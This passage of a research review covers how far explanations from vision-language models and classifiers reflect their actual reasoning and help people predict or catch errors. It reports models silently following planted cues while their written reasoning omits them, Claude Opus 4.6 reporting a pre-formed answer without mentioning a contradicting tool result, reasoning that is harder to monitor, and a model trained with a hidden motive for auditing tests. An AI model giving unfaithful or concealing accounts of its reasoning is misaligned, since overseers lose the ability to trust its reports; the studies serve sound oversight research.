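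In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested four open VLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the tasks used drawings of coloured polygons and recoloured photographs. The researchers marked the image to point to a wrong option, and in some runs added a written hint for the same option. The evidence stayed in place, so a purple polygon remained purple. They counted only questions the VLM had answered correctly without cues. Another language model then judged whether the VLM's reasoning mentioned each cue, and its labels matched people's in 112 of 113 sampled judgements.

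The table shows how many questions each model got wrong by following the cue. The figures in brackets are the number of silent errors, where the reasoning did not mention the cue.

| Task and model | Questions | Marks only | Marks and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 44 (40) | 49 (6) |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
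| Polygons, Gemma 3 | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL | 68 | 19 (19) | 57 (49 or 50) |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5 | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5 | 41 | 12 (12) | 27 (14) |
| Photographs, Gemma 3 | 26 | 8 (7) | 24 (23) |

On the polygons, Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors fell from 40 to 6 when the researchers added the hint, although the model made more errors overall. A test that counted only silent errors would have shown a large improvement. In the 49 errors with both cues, the model's reasoning mentioned only the hint in 35 cases and mentioned the marks in only eight. An analyst who read about the hint and deleted it from the prompt would still have a marked picture, and the marks alone misled the model 88 per cent of the time.

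Asking for more openness did not reliably help. When Qwen2.5-VL was told to state the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, its silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, but it still followed the cues on 39 of the 40. On 65 photographs, the same instructions raised the share of questions on which it followed the cues from 83 to 95 per cent.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested both cues on three commercial models, none of them its company's strongest. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 19 of 21 and mentioned them in 15 of those cases. On the recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in none of 48 cases and Claude in two of 49. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. The models can't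 be ranked from these figures, because there were so few questions and the results differed so much between tasks. Larger models may also behave differently.

The cues were artificial, but analysts' images often carry similar ones, such as a circle an earlier reviewer drew or a guess in the file name. If the reasoning mentions such a cue, the analyst has a reason to remove it and ask again, but a cue may have affected the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

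Some researchers doubt that failing to mention a cue makes reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three small language models on text-only questions, adding hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter. They argue that a hint can act through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never names it. For example, a hint might lead a model to give more weight to a reddish reflection on the polygon and therefore answer "red". The reasoning would correctly report the reflection's role but omit the hint's, so an analyst could check the reflection without learning that the answer depended on the hint. How often reasoning mentions a cue also depends on the test, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026)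 indicates.

### Replacing the reasoning

A more direct test replaces the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL on 50 photographs that carried both misleading cues. They placed different texts at the start of the model's response and then had it choose an option:

| Text supplied | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning from the run with cues | 3 |
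| Its reasoning from a run without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the run without cues | 38 |
| The reasoning without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The rise from 3 to 30 came mostly from the model copying a conclusion, not from good reasoning. Giving it the answer alone worked better than giving it the reasoning and answer together, and the reasoning without the answer was almost useless. The test was not entirely fair to the reasoning, because once the researchers removed the answer, the remaining text was mostly general strategy, with little specific to the picture.

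*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that mix text and visual evidence in their reasoning. Altering the text changed the answers considerably, but altering the visual evidence left them nearly unchanged. The researchers attribute this to training that rewarded the models for including visual steps without checking whether those steps were correct. If this also holds for models with a zoom tool, a crop of the number plate doesn't prove that the model used the crop to reach its answer.

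### Editing images to find what a model depends on

Researchers can also measure which cues a model depends on without reading any explanation. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, did this for 40 open VLMs with questions such as "is there a keyboard?". To measure dependence on the surrounding scene, they erased the object from a photograph, filled the gap with matching background, and left the objects that usually accompany it. A model that depends on the scene will still answer "yes". As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph:

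reliance = error rate with the misleading cue − error rate with the control

In a hypothetical case, a model wrongly reports a keyboard in 40 per cent of desk photographs from which it has been erased, and an absent giraffe in 5 per cent. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a reliance on the scene of 35 percentage points and removes errors that come from a general tendency to answer "yes". The editing itself might also leave traces that affect the answer, so the researchers made placebo edits. On the two models they checked, these edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

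They measured reliance on text in the image in a similar way, by comparing the effect of pasting in a sentence that denied a visible object with that of a sentence that agreed. Another version used a single word, as a sticker might show. Reliance on that word predicted very well which of nine other models would be misled by handwritten stickers in real photographs (a rank correlation of 0.93). The models that relied on pasted text were not clearly the same ones that relied on the scene, so an organisation would have to test for each cue separately.

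The measurements can help people choose a model. To predict each model's error rate on new material, the researchers multiplied its reliance on a cue by the share of questions where that cue would mislead, then added its ordinary error rate. On new images from two collections, where the cue was misleading for 80 per cent of the questions, the model with the lowest predicted error was wrong 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for the model with the lowest ordinary error rate. The method brought no such gain on a third collection.

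Reliance scores describe a model's general tendencies, so they can't show whether the scene caused a particular answer, but they can help an analyst decide which answers to check more closely. For example, if a model relies heavily on the scene, its report of a forklift at a loading dock deserves a closer look than its report of a forklift in a field.

### Translating internal activity into text

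A model's output may become a poorer guide to how it works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Several groups are therefore trying to read models' activations, the numbers they compute between input and output.

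Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic developed. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

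FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The versions in the paper had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and had fallen back on that earlier answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account. Analysts face a similar problem, because a VLM could appear to report what a zoomed image showed while giving an answer it had formed from the question.

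The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* quotes Anthropic's accuracy figures for claims about the text Opus 4.6 was reading: 64 per cent for the general theme, 28 per cent for named people or things, and 24 per cent for details. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several words and confirm them by other methods.

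A close reconstruction does not guarantee a true description either. In normal training, the verbaliser first learns from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports an experiment that replaced these guesses with deliberate nonsense, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting system reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal version's claims were plausible. Both versions usually quoted the latest word correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction.

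The method still helps investigators. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method's descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. The method takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which reads out individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers. They describe the work as preliminary.

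In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but the team judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Analysts also have reason for caution because published tests of these tools' descriptions mostly concern text, not images, and users of Claude, GPT or Gemini can't see the internal activity being described. Anthropic has released the tools' code and trained versions for several open models, so an organisation that runs its own model could experiment with them.

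### What a faithful explanation leaves open

A faithful explanation can still fail to reveal an error. For example, the map highlighted the van but didn't show that the classifier had mistaken its pale yellow color for white. A complete record of the model's calculations would be more faithful than any map, but nobody could read it in time to make a decision.

An explanation can also help without being faithful to the model. Sun and colleagues' video excerpts usually let a viewer check the label, even though the classifier that picked them was not used to flag the clip.

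How a user acts on an explanation depends on whether they look at it, understand it and can connect it to a possible mistake. Deletion curves and planted cues can't predict this, so researchers have to watch people make decisions. They sometimes show people deliberately mismatched explanations to see whether anyone notices.

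## Experiments in which people predict the model's errors and abilities

An explanation that improves someone's mental model of a system should help them predict its errors before they see its answers. Researchers test this by comparing the predictions of people who see explanations with those of people who don't.

### Learning from past answers

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, compared explanations with simple practice. They used a 2016 VQA model that chose among 1,000 answers and whose responses followed strong patterns. When asked the colour of a small object such as a drinks can, it might name the main colour in the picture, even if there was no can. It often based its answer on only the first few words of the question. These faults make a model predictable to anyone who notices them.

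The researchers recruited 280 online workers and gave each one a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", with 100 images, for a total of 28,000 responses. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others predicted its exact answer, which was harder because most of the images had nothing to do with the question. A worker might have to guess what colour the model would give for an umbrella in a picture without one. In some groups, workers saw the true result after each of the first 50 predictions. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

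| | Predicting failure | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.29% (always predict success) | 31.43% (always pick the model's commonest answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Without feedback, people were only slightly better than the simple rule at predicting failure, and they were worse than the rule at predicting exact answers. After fifty examples with feedback, their scores rose by 13 points for predicting failure and 30 points for predicting exact answers. They learned, for instance, that the model answered "What time is it?" with "daytime" rather than a clock time, and that it usually said it wasn't raining, whatever the picture showed.

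Other groups saw one of three explanations. One was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden, and the others were an attention map and a Grad-CAM map for the most likely answer. None made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw it with feedback, without feedback or only during practice. But the 280 workers were spread over two tasks, seven questions and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. It would probably have detected one as large as the gain from feedback.

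The Grad-CAM maps seemed to contain some information about errors. A small neural network that received the question and the map predicted failure with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for one that received ordinary image features instead of the map. These networks had learned from far more than 50 examples, so comparing them with people isn't fair. But people apparently couldn't extract this information by eye. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

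### Explanations that helped when the system was wrong

Alipour and colleagues got a more favourable result with a 2017 model and 90 participants in six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw an attention map, an attention map they could redraw, outlined objects, boxes combined with a scene graph and text, or all of these. The questions were much more varied than in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers left out counting and yes-or-no questions. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers, so the experiment tested what explanations add for people who already get feedback.

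Over 10,513 trials, the groups with explanations predicted more accurately than the control group. The difference was significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This is encouraging, because over-reliance does harm when the system is wrong. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because they seem to have been calculated as if every trial were independent, although each person contributed dozens or hundreds. The control group also had more practice. Sessions lasted an hour and explanations take time to read, so members of the control group completed about 275 trials each, while those who saw every explanation completed 56. The extra practice should have favoured the control group, so it can't account for the result.

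Before each prediction, participants rated how helpful the explanation was. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. This makes sense if people called an explanation helpful when it made a correct answer seem likely, and then predicted success. A designer who kept the highest-rated explanations might therefore keep the ones that make errors hardest to notice.

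Participants who saw every type of explanation did no better than those who saw fewer. In interviews afterwards, some said they felt overwhelmed, and others were confused when two explanations conflicted. Such a conflict could be a useful warning, but nobody had told participants to treat it as one.

The group with redrawable maps made two predictions for each question. They made the first using the model's own attention map, then saw whether the model was right. Next, they painted a new map, trying to correct a wrong answer or change a right one, and predicted how the model would do with it.

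This group was more confident in its first predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. Participants got better at predicting the effect of their own maps, though. Alipour and colleagues point out that painting changes only how the model weighs parts of the image, not how it interprets the question, and that participants had only one attempt per question. Being able to steer the system may also have made people feel that they understood it. If so, analysts would have reason to use such a tool to test a particular answer, and to be careful about drawing general conclusions from it.

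### What people read into a map

Members of the same team later found no benefit from attention maps. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, asked online workers to predict whether a transformer-based VQA model would answer correctly. The workers' predictions were correct 57.18 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.87 per cent of the time with attention maps.

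Workers predicted success more often when the map highlighted the region a person would look at to answer the question. This was not a reliable sign of success for this model, because its maps matched human attention about equally well when it was right (a rank correlation of 0.32) and when it was wrong (0.31). In one example, the map correctly highlighted a dump truck, but the model called it a pickup.

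To better help users anticipate the VQA model's errors, the team trained a second network to predict them. They used Grad-CAM to make an "error map" of the regions that led this network to predict failure. They paired it with two new attention maps, one from the part of the VQA model whose attention best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other from a network trained to imitate human attention.

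| Display | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Original attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Best-separating attention map and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

With the best-separating map, workers became 11 points better at predicting failures but 4.5 points worse at predicting successes, so part of the gain came from expecting errors more often. With the human-like map, they improved less on failures but did not get worse on successes. The second network's own predictions were right about 70 per cent of the time, so a plain warning such as "this answer is likely to be wrong" would have helped workers more than either map, if they had followed it.

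Saliency maps can also make predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. Workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong one from five options. In the better controlled of two experiments, different groups judged the same 200 photographs. Workers without maps were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who saw five saliency maps made by three methods.

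Accuracy fell especially sharply, from 59 to 41 per cent, on photographs where the classifier had probably relied on the background, for example by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when there was no curtain. The other four options were random labels, so people could often pick the right one by common sense, and the five maps may simply have distracted them. A good map should be most useful for photographs like these, because it could reveal that the classifier was responding to the room, but the result doesn't show what a single well-chosen map would do.

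*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps gave a modest benefit when people predicted a classifier's results. The 64 participants predicted whether the classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar pictures, each marked to show whether the classifier had succeeded, missed the animal or reported one that wasn't there. Participants who also saw saliency maps for these examples were right 60.7 per cent of the time, against 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The maps were for past cases with known results, not the new picture, so participants could use them to look for features that went with success or failure.

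### Judging general strengths and weaknesses

An analyst who can't predict individual errors might still learn which kinds of question a system handles badly. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, using questions about actions, attributes such as colour, objects and counts. Their older model, similar to the one in the 90-person experiment, answered 81 per cent of action questions correctly but 46 per cent of counting questions. A newer model, built on the language model BERT, was more accurate on all four types, but the order from most to least accurate was the same.

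Each participant saw 100 questions in blocks of four, one of each type, along with the model's five most likely answers and their probabilities. Half the participants also saw attention maps. After each block, participants ranked the four types by how well the model seemed to do on them. The researchers measured how closely these rankings correlated with the true order.

For the older model, the final correlation was 0.757 without maps and 0.805 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). For the newer model, it was 0.611 without maps and 0.921 with them. This gain is larger, but each group had only ten people. The group without maps also did worse on the newer model than the equivalent group did on the older one, although the correct ranking was the same, so an unusually weak comparison group may explain part of the gain.

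A more direct approach is to tell people what the system is good and bad at. Ferguson and colleagues explored the results of the Up-Down model from 2018 and wrote a short list by hand:

- If the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, the system is almost always right.
- If the question requires reading letters or numbers, it is almost always wrong.
- It usually gets "how many" questions right if the answer is 2, and sometimes if it is 1, but otherwise usually gets them wrong.
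- In all other cases, users should rely on their own judgement, knowing that the system is right slightly more often than wrong.

About 200 online workers saw the list on every screen, and a similar number worked without it. Both groups learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Accuracy was 63.9 per cent with the list and 61.4 per cent without it, a small but statistically significant difference. The list did not help with the many questions that fell under its last rule, and workers without it could pick up some of the same patterns from feedback. But showing the list takes almost no effort, and anyone with a set of questions the model has already answered could write a similar one.

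People can also learn a model's errors and abilities from examples, but it matters which ones they see. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) showed online workers how a VQA model answered a question about one image. The workers then predicted whether the model would answer the same question correctly about a new image, some after seeing two more examples. The researchers averaged the workers' accuracy on the model's right answers and on its wrong answers, so nobody could score well by always predicting success.

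Workers' predictions were correct 58.0 per cent of the time on average with no further examples and 62.3 per cent with two random ones. The best result, 64.9 per cent, came from showing real images that called for a different answer to the same question. But all of that gain came from cases where the model was right. When it was wrong, workers who saw these images foresaw the error 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.6 per cent for those with no examples. Edited versions of the original image, with objects removed, raised that figure to 54.5 per cent when human attention data guided the choice of objects, but didn't help when the model's own attention guided the choice.

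### Rationales and the appearance of ability

Sieker and colleagues tested whether written rationales help people notice a specific defect. They gave VQA systems greyscale versions of images that the 160 participants saw in colour. The participants didn't know about the change. Half saw only each system's answer, and half also saw its rationale. For each item, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

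The researchers used three systems trained on human or template-written rationales: PJ-X from 2018, NLX-GPT from 2022 and a 2023 variant, Uni-NLX. They chose items that a system answered correctly in colour but incorrectly in greyscale, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of the error. If the rationales exposed this defect, they should have lowered the ratings for colour. The table gives the average ratings for greyscale items across the systems and datasets.

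| Ability | Answer only | Answer and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Rationales raised every rating. The increase may have been fair for shapes, because they remain visible in greyscale and a rationale can show that the system identified them. But it was a mistake for colour. The rationales often named plausible colours that the systems could have guessed from the question or the context. In one case, NLX-GPT received a greyscale summer scene, answered "fall", and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. A participant could see that the trees were green, and so had a reason to think the system could see it too.

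The ratings were still low, because people could tell that the answers were wrong. Even without rationales they rated colour recognition slightly below most other abilities, which suggests that they could infer something about the defect from the wrong answers alone. Diagnosis was harder than it would be in practice, because each participant saw 32 items that mixed different systems and both kinds of input. An analyst who used one faulty system all day might notice the pattern, but the rationales would still make it harder to spot, because each one appears to show that the colour sensor is fine.

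### Why the results differ

Feedback helps people more when the cases they see are similar. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers saw the same question 100 times, and the model's answers to it followed regular patterns. Ferguson and colleagues' workers also received feedback, but on mixed questions, and reached little more than 60 per cent accuracy. An analyst who asks the same question about thousands of frames, such as whether there is a vehicle at the gate, should therefore gain a lot from practice, and more than someone who asks a new question about every image.

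Error maps, and examples of the model failing when an object disappears, relate more directly than attention maps to whether the model will be right. They produced some of the clearest improvements in people's ability to predict wrong answers. Attention maps were among the displays that helped in Alipour and colleagues' 90-person experiment, but they did not help in Ray and colleagues' later one. The two experiments used different models, questions and participants, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

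Users also have fewer errors to learn from when a model is more accurate. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' failure task, the model was wrong on about 42 per cent of the questions, so 50 practice examples contained about 21 errors. With a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 50 examples would contain about five errors, and a user would need about 210 examples to see 21. A better model's errors may also follow less obvious patterns.

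### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with people and a current VLM. But newer models' errors still follow patterns. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, small commercial models from 2025. For each one, a simple classifier that used only the inputs could predict which questions the model would get wrong. Given one question that the model failed and one that it answered correctly, the classifier would rank the failed one as riskier about 80 per cent of the time. It is not yet known whether people could learn these patterns from feedback.

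The closest recent experiment with people used only text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. When volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't settle the new question. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

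Experiments with VLMs in place of human judges show an effect similar to the one Sieker and colleagues found. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 VLMs decide whether answers about images were correct. Adding a plausible rationale cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 42.4 to 29.7 per cent on average, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent. The rationales made the judges more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but didn't clearly change how well they told the two apart. The effect varied between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when it saw rationales. These results can't replace a test with people, but they give a reason to doubt that the fluent rationales of newer models have solved the problem.

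### From predicting errors to relying on answers

Predicting a model's errors before seeing its answers can help an analyst decide what to check. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an analyst checks every answer they expect to be wrong. At the rates Ray and colleagues measured without explanations, the analyst would check about 39 answers and catch 10 of the 20 errors. With the best-separating attention map and the error map, they would check about 44 and catch 12, still missing eight. Checking 44 answers at random would catch about nine.

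Someone who expected the model to succeed may still notice its error after seeing the answer, for example if it reports a van where there is plainly a bus. People who predict the model's errors poorly may therefore still rely on it appropriately when the image is easy to read.

Knowing the model's likely answer is also useful at that point. If a model answers "no" to "Is it raining?" for almost every picture, the analyst learns very little from a "no", but a rare "yes" deserves attention. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers learned habits of this kind from 50 examples. The experiment tested only their predictions, and the researchers left to later work the question of whether such knowledge improves what people and models achieve together.

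## Experiments in which people accept or reject answers about images

An analyst who can see a system's answer can look for signs that it is wrong instead of having to predict whether the system will succeed. Several experiments have asked people to judge answers or categories that a system had already produced. In some, people could see the picture, in one they had to work out which of several pictures the system was describing, and in another they had only text.

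### Judging predictions from their explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge image classifiers by their explanations. The classifiers sorted photographs into 200 bird species or into the everyday categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Workers saw the photograph and the explanation but not the name of the predicted category. If they had seen the name, they could have rejected an obvious error, such as "teapot" for a picture of a dog, without using the explanation.

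The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: the Grad-CAM map and those produced by BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet, a classifier from 2019, scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up the scores for each category, so its heat map shows what each patch contributed. ProtoPNet, also from 2019, compares parts of the picture with ten stored image patches for each species and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree checks at each step of a decision tree whether the picture contains a particular stored patch.

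In the first task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and decided whether it was right.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
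| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

Workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every case. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions, whether right or wrong. The experiment can't establish that, because it had no group without explanations. The category names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. The workers may have assumed that a classifier is usually right. The last column is more informative, and it shows that most of the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

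In the second task, workers saw explanations for four possible categories side by side and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. For birds the classifier had identified correctly, workers scored 71.2 per cent with Grad-CAM, 54.5 with ProtoPNet, 45.6 with BagNet and 33.8 with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, their scores fell to 26.4 per cent with Grad-CAM and 32.0 with BagNet. The researchers did not run this test on ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

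Workers also had to say which of the four categories the classifier had chosen. When the classifier got a bird wrong, workers identified its choice from the Grad-CAM maps 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps therefore gave them some information about the classifier's choice but almost none about the right answer. These workers also saw maps for the rival answers, but they were not bird experts and could not use these maps to correct the classifier.

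The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree apply to simplified displays. A full ProtoTree explanation can involve ten decisions, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so workers in the experiment made only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the experiment also grouped the stored patches by category and hid their similarity scores, so people did not see how such models reach a decision. The objection is fair, but a tool for busy analysts would probably need similar simplifications.

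Workers still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it for low-risk work such as naming birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk work such as driving. These were stated preferences, and each of the 19 studies had only 50 participants, but the results are a reason not to choose a system by asking users what they like.

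### Comparing a new case with labelled examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had much better results with example-based explanations in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* Thirty-three staff members of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US acted as assistant botanists. A classifier suggested the species of a leaf, such as hazel, and they chose whether to follow the suggestion. The classifier was a simple statistical model that used 14 measurements of each leaf and was right 71 per cent of the time. Each participant made 27 main decisions in every condition, 20 of them with a correct suggestion. After each decision, participants learned whether the classifier had been right.

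The explanation was a set of labelled leaves from the training data. To choose them, the software linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours, followed the shortest paths outward from the new leaf, and kept the paths that reached a different species. Participants therefore saw similar leaves of the suggested species, the closest leaves of rival species, and some in between. If a rival species looked more like the new leaf than the suggested species did, the participant had a reason to reject the suggestion.

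People made more good decisions with every display than with the suggestion alone. Yang and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, for which 0.8 usually counts as large. In the comparisons they cite, d was 0.84 for good decisions overall and −1.01 for following wrong suggestions. The examples therefore reduced over-reliance, which would have increased if they had simply made people more likely to accept any suggestion.

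The form of the examples mattered even more. Half the conditions showed the leaves as photographs, and the other half showed them as charts with a petal for each measurement. Participants made far better decisions with photographs (d = 1.90) and followed fewer wrong suggestions (d = −1.63). The charts were closer to what the classifier had used, since it received only the measurements, but the photographs were more useful because people can compare two leaves by eye much more easily than two sets of 14 numbers.

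People made about equally good decisions when the photographs were arranged in a grid, a tree or a network diagram, although they tended to rate the grid as the most helpful. With charts, the tree and the network led to better decisions than the grid.

Participants in this experiment had an easier job than an analyst does. There were only ten species, so they saw each one repeatedly, and they learned the correct answer within seconds. Participants got the same feedback in the conditions without explanations, so feedback alone can't explain the gain, but it may have taught them how to interpret the examples. An analyst who compares a vehicle with labelled photographs from an archive may not learn for months whether the identification was right, if at all.

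### Questioning a system to find a hidden picture

In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran a game in which players guessed which of a set of pictures a VQA model was answering questions about. Players could see all the pictures and had to decide how far to believe each answer. In the controlled version, 69 online workers played 1,469 games, alternating between five games with explanations and five without.

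Showing players the model's answers to related questions produced the clearest gain in win rate, about 7 percentage points. Attention maps alone made no reliable difference, with players winning 66.7 per cent of games with them and 64.9 per cent without. Players who saw both maps and related answers won 69.0 per cent of those games, against 63.3 per cent of their games without explanations. This gain was no larger than that from related answers alone, so the maps apparently added nothing.

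An example shows how an explanation could help. The player asks how many people are in the picture, and the model answers five. Only one candidate obviously shows five people, so the player would naturally pick it. But the display also shows how the model would process the other candidates, and its maps suggest that the model would also count five people in a second picture. A player who notices this likely mistake can keep both pictures in play and ask another question, since the game allows further questions.

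Ray and colleagues had other workers rate how correct the answers and explanations were. In games where most of the answers were wrong, players won significantly more often with at least one reasonably good explanation than with no explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered the win rate, probably because they led players to disbelieve correct answers. However, Ray and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad explanations to games. The model may have produced good explanations for pictures it handled better in general, and those games would have been easier to win anyway.

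Players also came to want explanations. In an earlier version of the game, about 60 people in six teams spent one point on each question and could spend two more to buy explanations. They bought at least one in 61 per cent of games in the first half of the contest and 91 per cent in the second. Teams won 47 per cent of the games in which they bought explanations and 28 per cent of the others. These win rates are weaker evidence than the controlled results, because the teams chose when to buy and may have bought more often in games they were playing carefully.

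### Two scores for a rationale when nobody can see the picture

A blind person who asks a phone what is in front of them has to judge the answer without seeing the picture. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), He, Srinivasan and colleagues tried to help such users by scoring the VLM's rationale and showing the score beside it.

Their first score, Visual Fidelity, measures whether the rationale matches the picture. A language model turns the rationale's claims about the picture into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?". A second VLM then looks at the picture and answers them:

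Visual Fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

The second score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the rationale supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. The software hides any mention of the options in the rationale and turns each option into a sentence, such as "The photo reflects noon". Another model estimates the probability that the rationale implies each sentence:

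Contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all the options

In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is what period of the day a photograph reflects, and the options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The VLM answers "noon", but the correct answer is "afternoon". Its rationale mentions a clock on the side of a building and claims that the light and shadows show the sun at its peak. The checking model confirms only half of the claims, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The rationale supports noon at 0.98, afternoon at 0.72, morning at 0.01 and dawn hardly at all. Contrastiveness is therefore:

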